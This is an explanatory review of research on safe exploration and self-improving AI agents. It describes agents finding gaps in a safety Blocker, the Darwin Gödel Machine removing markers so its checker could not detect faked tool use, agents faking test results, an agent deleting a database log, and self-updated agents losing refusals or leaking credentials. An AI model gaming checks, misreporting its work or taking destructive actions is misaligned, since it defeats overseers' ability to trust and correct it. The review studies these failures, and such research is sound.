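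*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask. The agent already has a policy for familiar situations and decides in each round whether to use it or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Using the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for using the policy is positive in the most familiar situation and changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation.

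Their first impossibility result shows that the agent needs to be cautious. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, an agent that commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss. Most such agents would notice nothing wrong, because three quarters would start at a distance of 4 or less. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing doesn't help.

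The second result shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every situation in a task of T rounds is at distance T. Committing might always earn 1 or always earn 1 − LT, and the agent can find out which only by trying. If L is 1 and T is 1,000, one try could lose 999, but never trying could mean giving up 1,000. Either way, the regret could be about T. This resembles the Heaven or Hell problem, except that the agent can avoid both.

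Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that learns safely enough to have a useful guarantee. It always abstains if the distance is greater than about ln T, where T is the number of rounds (ln T is 13.8 for a million rounds). It divides the closer region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful, so the agent learns from losses it can recover from.

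If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most a constant times

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P

where P is the probability that a situation is farther away than ln T. The first term covers learning inside the trusted region, and the second covers opportunities the agent misses outside it. The average regret per round goes to zero for any fixed distribution. However, in one dimension, leaving out constants, the first term alone gives an average of about 1.9 after a million rounds. An agent that always abstained would never have an average regret above 1. The bound therefore doesn't show that learning beats doing nothing until the task is at least 20 million rounds long.

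The model also assumes that abstaining is harmless. That may be true for a program that recommends investments, but a self-driving car can't stop making decisions on a motorway. The agent told to free disk space can't safely do nothing either, because the database may stop accepting orders when the disk fills up. Liaw and Plaut also point out that in their model, enough good rounds can make up for any error if the task is long enough, which isn't true of losing the only copy of a company's records.

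### How realistic the assumptions are

A mentor has to be available, but Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system could have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. The number of questions asked over a million steps supports this doubt. At 30 seconds per answer, a person would need more than six working weeks to answer the roughly 32,000 questions in one dimension, and over two years to answer the 534,000 in ten dimensions. Another AI system could answer faster, but somebody would have to establish that it was safe.

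In practice, the mentor also has to be fast. These models assume that nothing changes until the mentor answers, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres if the human driver needs two seconds to look up and understand the problem.

The proofs differ in how competent the mentor must be. Kosoy's advisor must never take a ruinous action, because the agent would treat that action as safe. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues work with an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor would have emptied pg_xlog, the agent can have zero regret and still lose the database. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid a use if no such mentor exists.

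What the agent asks its mentor also matters. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor might never carry out a dangerous series of actions because it is so complicated, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. In these proofs, the mentors choose the action themselves. The proofs don't cover the harder job of an operator who only approves or rejects an agent's proposals, as in many deployed products.

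The hardest requirement may be that the agent must recognize unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that it measures distances between inputs perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built. Neither new walkers nor the models that Singh and colleagues tested could reliably detect when something had changed. If the agent misses an unfamiliar situation, nothing in the proof limits the harm from its next mistake, and a single mistake may cause a catastrophe. The pessimistic agent doesn't need to measure distance, but the true world must be among those it considers, and it needs far more computing power than anyone has.

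None of these proofs covers an agent that rewrites its own algorithm. The stored answers in Plaut and colleagues' design describe the mentor, so they remain correct if the agent becomes more capable. But the guarantee would no longer hold if the agent changed how it measured the distance between situations, or if it summarised its memory and lost track of which answer belonged to which situation. An agent could also build a successor that never asks the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* lists how to prevent unsafe successors among its open problems.

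## Experiments with learners that explore under safety limits

The agents with the strongest guarantees either need more computing power than anyone has or ask their mentors an impractical number of questions. Researchers who train robots by reinforcement learning usually accept less protection, but they can run their agents and count the mistakes. Many of these agents start with no prior knowledge.

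### A limit on average harm

Most of this work gives the agent a cost cₜ at each step as well as a reward rₜ. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r₁ + … + r_T | π]

while keeping

E[c₁ + … + c_T | π] ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designers choose. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, set d at 25 per episode for a collection of simulated robot tasks. In some of these, the cost is 1 for every step on which the robot breaks a speed limit, so a robot that speeds on 20 steps of every episode counts as safe.

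Because the limit applies to the average, it permits rare disasters. Suppose a robot causes no harm in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and damage scored as a cost of 20,000 in the remaining one. Its average cost is 20, which is within the limit. Many versions also discount later costs. If the weight of a cost falls by 1% with each step, a crash at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a crash at the start.

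Some constraints are stricter than a limit on the average cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds d, an almost-sure constraint requires this probability to be zero, and a per-step constraint limits the cost of each step. The robot in the example would still satisfy a chance constraint of 1%, since it exceeds the limit in only 0.1% of episodes. Tomilin and colleagues chose to limit the average because this is the most common form of constraint in practical work.

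### A human who blocks disastrous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn without a single disaster. They used three Atari games and declared one outcome in each to be catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. Training had three stages:

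1. A person watched the game in slow motion for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a disastrous action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block doubtful actions too.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

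Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Under oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders while learning to play well. In Road Runner, agents still died, but the rate fell from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Penalizing disastrous moves without blocking them did not work as well. Agents trained this way made far fewer of these moves but never stopped making them. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer experienced the penalty for entering it, and its probability of trying the disastrous move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

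An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but the agent eventually found a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The agent's death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training examples and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A long safe record is weak evidence that a filter works if the learner can gain reward by finding gaps in it.

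Supervision becomes more expensive as the agent becomes more careful. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. If an agent already avoided most catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 observations, collecting the same number of examples would take about 110 days. The experiments also included only disasters that a person could avert at the last moment. A supervisor can block a command that empties pg_xlog, a PostgreSQL database's transaction log, if they understand what the command does, but some accidents begin with a choice that looks harmless.

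### A second policy that finds the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) jointly trained a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to return everything to its starting state. Before each action, the reset policy estimates its chance of getting back afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. To guard against overconfidence, the agent normally keeps 20 separate estimates and stops if any is too low.

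As the reset policy improves, the agent can go further from the start. If the reset policy repeatedly fails to bring the agent back, a person has to reset the system by hand. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced these manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

The researchers also tested simulated robots. An arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training, and a running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many. But ordinary training resets the robot after every episode, even if nothing has gone wrong, so these figures measure the labour saved rather than the damage prevented. Comparing thresholds gives better evidence about damage. With a more cautious threshold, the arm needed a third fewer manual resets and earned nearly the same reward.

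Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. The method therefore offers little protection against the first accident. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

### Learning which changes are permanent

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) describes another method, which uses the order of events to infer whether a change is permanent. A door may be open before it is closed, or the reverse, but a vase is always whole before it is broken. The researchers train a network to guess which of two observations came first. If the network can do so with confidence, the change between them is probably irreversible, and the agent can reject actions that seem likely to cause such a change.

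In one test world, Turf, the agent permanently spoils any grass it steps on. The network first learned from recordings of an agent that moved at random, then filtered the actions of a new learner, which spoiled no grass during its own training. This result is impressive, but it doesn't count the grass that the random agent must have trampled in the recordings for the network to learn from. A company could use the method this way if it had records of past accidents or a disposable copy of the system.

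Judging reversibility from the order of recorded events can also mislead. If an agent in the recordings always logs in before opening a file and never logs out, logging in looks irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for using one threshold everywhere and a fixed time window, which can miss ways back that take many steps. Its alternative estimates reversibility from the agent's continuing experience and adds a rollback to undo bad steps. Such a rollback is much easier to provide in a simulator than in a real kitchen, where the bad step may have broken glasses.

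### Penalties for closing off options

Some irreversible actions are necessary, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore used a penalty instead of a ban. At each step the agent receives

reward − λ × D

where D measures how far the agent has changed the world from a baseline, and λ sets how much this matters. In the version they recommend, D is the average loss of reachability:

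D = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states s, and R measures how easily the agent can reach s, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose there are 100 states, all fully reachable at first. Pushing a box into a corner might put 40 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.4λ, while pushing it sideways might put five out of reach, for a penalty of 0.05λ.

In the Box world, a simpler penalty depended only on whether the agent could return exactly to the starting state. Moving the box in any direction made this impossible, so the agent got the full penalty whichever way it pushed the box. It therefore took the shortest route, which left the box stuck in a corner. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and kept the box out of the corner.

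The baseline for measuring an agent's side effects matters just as much. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Agents that lost reward for any lasting difference from the starting state took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start fixed this but caused another problem in the Vase world. There, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back to be broken, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, including the later effects of each choice, avoided both problems.

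These results are for the finished policy. The agents began by acting entirely at random, became less random over 9,000 episodes, and then ran for 1,000 episodes without exploring. The researchers judged performance on the last 100 episodes. An agent that has just started can't use this method to protect a vase, because it hasn't learned what becomes unreachable when the vase breaks.

The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside tiny worlds. Doing nothing is sometimes a poor baseline. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road and the car would crash without steering, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A large enough reward can also outweigh any penalty. An agent rewarded for free disk space might still delete the customers' archive if λ, the weight on the penalty, is too small.

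### Violations during training and afterwards

Researchers need to count violations during training separately from those of the finished policy. In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues call a finished policy safe if its average cost stays below the limit, and they cover violations during training in an appendix. A learner could exceed the limit in many training episodes and still produce a policy that they would call safe.

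Some newer methods prevent most or all violations during training. In ten training runs reported in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a method that looks ahead using a predictive model had no violations, while *Leave no Trace* and the controller based on the order of events still had some. The new method stopped many attempts early in training, when it had learned the least, and fewer later. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters, which replace unsafe actions before the agent can take them, can sharply reduce or eliminate training violations without reducing performance.

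An agent can avoid safety violations without being overly cautious. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a test on Martian terrain in which a newer method identified 1,979 states as safe and had no violations while exploring. An older method identified 674 and had one violation. Neither method had violations after it stopped exploring, and the newer method's final policy earned a higher average reward (0.981 against 0.567).

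When violations occur, they tend to come early in training. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how far training has progressed when 90% of the violations have occurred, and finds that they become much rarer in the later stages. The robots in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generally had no more violations than those trained by comparable methods, and often fewer, except in the first rounds of training. A low average over the whole of training is therefore not very reassuring if a violation might do irreparable harm.

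A policy can also remain unsafe after training because breaking the limits earns it a higher score. An ordinary learner in the same study learned a safe policy on some tasks, but on a drone task and an air hockey task its final policy still broke the limits and scored higher as a result. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even among methods designed to respect a limit, most struggled to settle on a consistently safe policy because training kept oscillating around the boundary. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven methods on eight tasks and found that none was best on all of them, and that learning safe behaviour from camera images was still largely unsolved.

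An agent that causes no catastrophes during training can still learn an unsafe policy. The Pong agent caused none under the Blocker, but it kept attempting about one every 100 episodes. If its operators had removed the Blocker because of this record, those attempts would have caused catastrophes.

### Robots that learn in the physical world

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called SOOPER in simulation and on real hardware. A robot starts with a cautious policy that is safe but not very good at the task, and a second policy explores for something better. At each step, SOOPER adds the safety penalties so far to a pessimistic estimate of the penalties from taking the proposed action and then letting the cautious policy finish. If the total would reach the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

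Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has used 10. If the estimate for the next action is 12, the robot can take it, because the total would be 22. If the estimate is 16, the total would be 26, so the cautious policy takes control. The estimate includes an extra margin for uncertainty, so the robot can explore further as it learns more about how it moves. It tries riskier actions inside its own learned model, where an attempt ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken control.

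Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings is well calibrated. The robot therefore already has a safe way to act when it starts learning the task. The guarantee still allows rare disasters because it covers only expected, discounted cost.

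*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports safe exploration on real hardware. The method draws a finite sample of possible models of how the robot moves, and the robot must satisfy the safety constraints in all of them. If every sampled model leaves out a slippery patch on the floor, this check probably won't protect the robot from it.

The robot in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a simpler safeguard. It follows fixed geometric rules, without another robot or a person to supervise it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further than the Atari Blocker by using a learned model to decide when to interrupt a robot, what the robot should do instead and when to give control back. A human can still take over as a last resort.

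A learner can draw the wrong lesson from such rescues. If an object starts slipping from a robot's grip and a person completes the lift, a robot that counts the whole attempt as a success may repeat the bad grip. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by not crediting the robot's earlier actions for success that came after the person took over.

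How well simulated results carry over to real robots depends on what the simulator leaves out. The air hockey robot's training model omitted the motors' torque and the low-level controller, so faster play caused small violations. A simulator can give the exact position of every object, but a real robot must estimate positions from noisy sensors, so it may not be able to determine whether it has reset the scene. Luo and colleagues add that success in simulation can't establish that physical contact will be safe.

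The amount of practice required is another obstacle. Each agent in *CRAX* trained for 500 million steps. A real robot taking 50 steps a second would have to move continuously for almost four months to match that, which would cause wear and might damage it. The hardware tests of SOOPER and the sampling method show that safe learning outside a simulator is possible, but they don't show that a robot could learn any task safely in a crowded home.

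### Two periods of exposure

Luo and colleagues distinguish two periods in which a self-improving robot can do harm. While it tries out a change, the danger comes from exploring, collecting data, resetting the scene and testing candidates. After it adopts the change, it may behave in ways its existing monitors and recovery routines were not built to handle.

Accidents during practice and software faults can compound. A robot might crush an object while practising, a revised reset routine might then leave it out of the gripper's reach, and a faulty detector might record the attempt as useful experience. The next version of the robot would learn from the accident as if the attempt had succeeded, and rolling back the software wouldn't repair the object.

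Most of the experiments above concern the first period. Protecting the second requires retesting the safeguards whenever the robot changes something they depend on. For example, a speed limit that was safe for one gripper may be dangerous for another. The same applies to agents that edit their own code or memory, although they can often test a new version on a disposable copy first.

### Language models that explore before acting

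An agent built on a language model may rely too soon on what it already knows. The agent that emptied pg_xlog, for example, never checked what the directory was for. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this premature exploitation in *Look Before You Leap* and tested whether a period of exploration would help.

The researchers put models in three text-based worlds involving household chores, science experiments and crafting. Each model had up to 100 steps to explore without a task. The researchers measured what share of a list of important places, objects and possible actions each model discovered. They then gave each model's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared its success at tasks with and without the notes.

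Claude Opus 4.5, which is no longer a leading model, was the best explorer in the test. It discovered 89.5% of the items on average, and its notes raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 discovered 49.3%, and its notes raised success by 2.0 points. Notes from Qwen3-4B itself, which discovered only 28.5%, lowered success by 2.2 points. Short or repetitive exploration can therefore be worse than none, perhaps because it gives the agent misleading or incomplete information.

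Training a model only to complete tasks can make it explore less. After such training, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Ye and colleagues therefore trained another version that alternated between tasks and exploration, with a reward for each. When both versions could explore first, the one with exploration training succeeded on 79.5% of tasks and the other on 73.5%. Exploration training also helped agents notice failure. In failed attempts, agents with this training repeated themselves 24.9% of the time and recovered from 20.1% of errors, while those trained only on tasks repeated themselves 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error.

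*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews its failed attempts, stores tips for the next attempt in memory, and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. By contrast, an ordinary agent told to turn on a red light bulb kept trying to use a bulb that wasn't in the room. Compared with a standard training method, the new approach improved results by 128.6% in a simulated science laboratory and 11.3% in a simulated shop.

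Neither study measured harm, and their simulated worlds give agents little reason to be careful. On a real server, a bonus for unfamiliar states could reward an agent for emptying a directory it had never emptied before. An operator could instead restrict the first stage to commands that only read information. Those commands would have been enough to find out which version of PostgreSQL the server ran and what pg_xlog was for, but sometimes an agent can learn what a command does only by running it.

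## Experiments with agents that improve themselves

An agent that explores and keeps its notes for later tasks has already changed itself slightly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, sort such changes by the part of the agent they affect:

- **Model:** the agent trains on problems it has made up or chosen, which alters the language model's parameters.
- **Memory:** it saves past experiences or lessons and reads them before later tasks.
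- **Tools:** it writes or downloads a program and keeps it for reuse.
- **Workflow:** it rearranges the steps it follows, for example by writing three answers and choosing the best.

After each task, the agent updates itself by a rule of the form

A′ = f(A, τ, r)

where A is the agent with its four parts, τ is the record of what it did, r is the feedback, and A′ is the agent that takes on the next task. Designers choose f to improve performance on later tasks. If they measure only performance, nothing in f protects the agent's habit of refusing to write a virus.

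### Misevolution in each part

Shao and colleagues called the resulting drift "misevolution" and looked for it in all four parts. They used models from 2025 and earlier, which their developers have since replaced.

To study changes to the model, the researchers tested language models that had trained by setting themselves problems and solving them. Every model became less safe, even when its practice problems contained nothing harmful. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers followed through 200 training steps. One agent stopped avoiding clicks on phishing sites after it trained itself to use a computer. Extra safety training repaired little of the damage. It raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Going back to a saved copy of the old model would restore its caution, but the agent would lose what it had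 learned.

The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software bugs three times and saved the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. With the strategies, it produced the harmful result for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, and in the remaining quarter it neither refused nor succeeded. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without reflecting on it. When they told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

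Memory can also change an agent's behavior abruptly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for the first 50 rounds of conversation. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. In the test at round 60, it failed badly. An operator who tested it at round 50 would have had no warning. In another case, a medical agent drew on its past successes and offered only reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

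To test how agents make and reuse tools, the researchers gave them 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in a pair might be to unpack an archive file, and the agent could write and save a tool for this. The second might involve an archive built to overwrite a system file. Averaged over eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In 34.5% of the second tasks the saved tool was faulty, and in another 31.0% the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Self-improvement may not explain all of these failures, because an agent that wrote new code for every task might make some of the same mistakes.

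Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised this rate to 69.0%.

An automatic method tuned an agent's workflow for ordinary programming problems. The resulting design looked harmless. The agent writes three solutions, and a final step combines them or chooses one. With this workflow, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful answers rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The final step tended to favor the most detailed solution, which is usually good for ordinary programs, but when the request is for malware, the most detailed solution is often the one that works.

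### Unsafe skills that outlast the task

A skill is a written procedure that an agent saves for reuse. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The user wants the hook to send the project's local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a team server. The agent does this and saves the procedure as its standard way to set up hooks. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard hooks in a new copy of a project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends the local settings files to the same outside address. Without the skill, it would have handled the second request safely.

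Harm spreads this way only if the agent saves an unsafe skill, loads it again later and follows it. Mao and colleagues tested each step in 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, they gave the agent nine malicious tasks, alternating with nine related harmless ones, and then three more harmless tasks in a new session, where it kept only its skills. The experiment therefore shows what happens after somebody has led an agent into doing harm, but it does not measure how often an agent with honest users would go wrong.

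The researchers tested 21 combinations of four agent programs and several methods of learning skills, all on the same language model. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the new session and 15 did harm there. On average, agents did harm in 13.1% of new-session tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%, which is good evidence that the malicious tasks caused most of the harm.

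In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after just three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% is hard to reconcile with the control's 1.5%, so the increase is more informative than the exact levels.

Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which works as follows:

1. When the agent writes a skill, a critic scores its risk and marks the unsafe passages.
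2. A second component deletes or narrows those passages. It may not add any text.
3. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and the critic gives it a lower risk score. Otherwise the original goes into the library with the critic's assessment attached.
4. When a later task calls for a skill, SafeEvolve weighs each candidate's usefulness against its risk.
5. If a task ends in harm, every skill the agent loaded for it gets a mark against it. Enough marks retire the skill.

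The researchers tested SafeEvolve on one agent program, OpenClaw, with two methods of learning skills. They compared it with other safeguards, including a version of the same controls that looked only at usefulness and SecureClaw, a security add-on made by another group:

| Safeguard | New-session tasks with harm | New-session tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
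| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm the most but made the agent noticeably less useful. SafeEvolve-UP, a variant that checks whether a repaired skill still works, recovered most of the lost usefulness. Each row covers 150 tasks, so the agent did harm in six tasks with SafeEvolve and seven with SecureClaw. A one-task difference is no reason to prefer SafeEvolve, especially since the agent completed many more tasks with SecureClaw. Pruning skills based on usefulness alone removed more than half of the harm, perhaps because many unsafe skills also worked poorly.

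### Failures without an attacker

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures that nobody was trying to cause. They gave personal-assistant agents a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. Each agent first did five ordinary tasks and could update itself as it went. The feedback it received rewarded efficiency, completeness or consistency. The researchers then switched off updating and gave the agent five tests, each of which it could complete safely. An otherwise identical agent that never updated itself took the same tests.

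The updates were often sensible for the task that prompted them. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when the tool's user requested it. Other agents turned a preference for complete answers into a rule for every future task, including tasks where some of the information should have stayed private.

Agents that had updated themselves failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts at safety tests (32.2%), and unchanged copies of them failed 833 (24.3%). Self-improvement therefore added about eight percentage points to a failure rate that was already high. The attempts include every version tried by an automatic procedure, which rewrote each test up to five times to find one that the changed agent would fail and its unchanged copy would pass. The eight-point difference may be somewhat too large, since the rewriting steered the tests towards the changed agents' weaknesses. The changed agents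 failed 316 of the 720 tests and the unchanged copies failed none, but this comparison greatly exaggerates the effect because it counts only the results of that search.

In the 720 selected tests, the changed agents also completed more of the tasks than their twins (47.2% against 35.7%). An operator who looked only at completed tasks would therefore have approved of the updates.

Changes to tools and skills were the most dangerous, leading to failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to the agent's standing instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. Faulty tools are also harder to catch, because an agent's written reasoning can look harmless even when it calls a tool whose code leaks private data. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads this reasoning, and it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught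 about nine in ten failures that came from instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from tools.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its own measure

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent and adds new versions to an archive. In each round:

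1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The underlying language model never changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a standard test, up from 20.0%. The improvements were mundane, such as a more precise tool for editing files and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that discarded every agent that did worse than its parent would not have produced it.

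When its context grew long, the language model sometimes wrote out the results of a test run without running any tests, and no new feature had addressed this. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, explains in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the agent then read these fake results and continued as though its code had passed.

The researchers tried to get the system to correct its own faked tool use. They had the agents' code record special markers whenever a tool really ran. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent scored up to 2 points for avoiding this and using its tools properly. In 150 rounds, one line of agents reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking program could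 not detect that the model was still faking its tool use.

It is unclear whether the agent was trying to cheat. The researchers had hidden the checking code from it, and its comment in the edit described only a switch to a structured format. But such gaming was more common when agents could see the checking code, so at least some of them may have been exploiting what they read. A change that disables the measure gets a perfect score even if the agent made it by accident, and that score makes the agent more likely to have offspring.

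The researchers caught the trick by reading the archive, which keeps every change. They also ran the system in a sandbox and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour. The agents could not change the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, so no agent could edit the record of what it had done.

### A saved permission that stops being valid

A change an agent makes to itself can also be correct at first and become dangerous when something else changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that need permission for each protected action.

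Suppose the original program requests permission from the service before every action. Each check uses 12 units and each action uses 1. A language model revises the program to use fewer units. The new version saves the result of its first check and the version number of the user's access token (a kind of digital pass). Before each later action, it checks only whether that number has changed, which uses 1 unit. For 100 requests, the original program uses 1,300 units and the revised one uses 212. The revised program passes every test because, under the current rules, any change in permission also changes the version number.

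The service then introduces delegation, so an assistant may have access only because a manager does. If somebody cancels the manager's access, the assistant loses permission too, but the version number of the assistant's token stays the same. The revised program sees the same number and keeps acting, even though nobody has attacked the system or added a bug to the program. The original program is still correct because it checks with the service every time.

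A self-improving system may keep running the unsafe program even though new tests would reveal the problem. The researchers let language models improve such programs in 48 separate histories. Half used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring programs, and the rest used OpenEvolve, a similar system. Every program the system selected in the first eight rounds had passed all the tests, and then the rules changed.

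The archive stored each program with the score it had earned when first tested. In 22 of the 48 histories, choosing by those scores kept the same unsafe program in use until the experiment ended at round 100, even though every one of those archives contained a correct program. In one history, the unsafe program dated from round 3 and correct ones from rounds 9 and 13. The unsafe program's stored score was about 0.108, but it would have scored zero under the new tests. When the researchers had the system retest the archive, it switched to the program from round 13 before any new code was written.

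In a matched comparison that ran to round 60, retesting left no unsafe programs in the 48 histories, compared with 22 without it. Retesting can catch only the faults that its tests cover, and a separate set of tests with new combinations of events still found three unsafe programs among the 48. One of these saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, and the program then treated its old decision about request B as current.

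All 22 unsafe programs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer of the two models writing the revisions. In other permission tasks, where the rules never changed, programs revised by the same model were correct at all 792 points the researchers checked. That perfect record did not guarantee that the model's programs would be safe when the rules changed.

### When every replacement fails

Stored scores are not the only way for a known fault to survive. Many systems update themselves by a simple rule. In each round, a model proposes two revisions, and the system tests both of them along with the current program. Let P be the set of programs that pass. Then

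next program = the best program in P, if P contains any

next program = the current program, if P is empty

The second line rejects updates that fail their tests. But if P is empty, the current program has failed too, and the system keeps running it despite having just found it to be unsafe.

In one recorded run, a model sped up a program that must ask for a user's consent. The revision cut the resources used for routine work from 1,584 units to 396 by reusing consent that might no longer apply. The full tests began in round 4, and the program failed them every time. Every proposed replacement also failed, so the program stayed in use until the experiment ended at round 12. In 24 hidden test sequences, it took 15 unauthorised actions.

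To isolate the effect of the rule, Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and asked two strong models for replacements. All the candidates failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and in eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14 cases, the usual rule left an unsafe program running, and going back to the original program restored safety. This result follows from the two rules, since the researchers knew that the original was correct. But the experiment also shows that strong models sometimes produce no safe replacement, leaving an older version as the only safe option.

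Such failures lasted much longer with weaker models. In a larger set of histories, the system ran an unsafe program 346 times after full testing had begun. Each time, it ran the same program as in the previous round, and every alternative had failed. Qwen3 Coder accounted for 345 of these runs.

The choice of which program to edit also matters. After three weaker models spent six rounds repairing failed programs, 14 of 42 were still unsafe. Only one was unsafe when the same models started each repair from the original program. A failed program may be a poor starting point because the faulty shortcut is already part of its design. The stronger models did well from either starting point.

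### Going back to a version that still works

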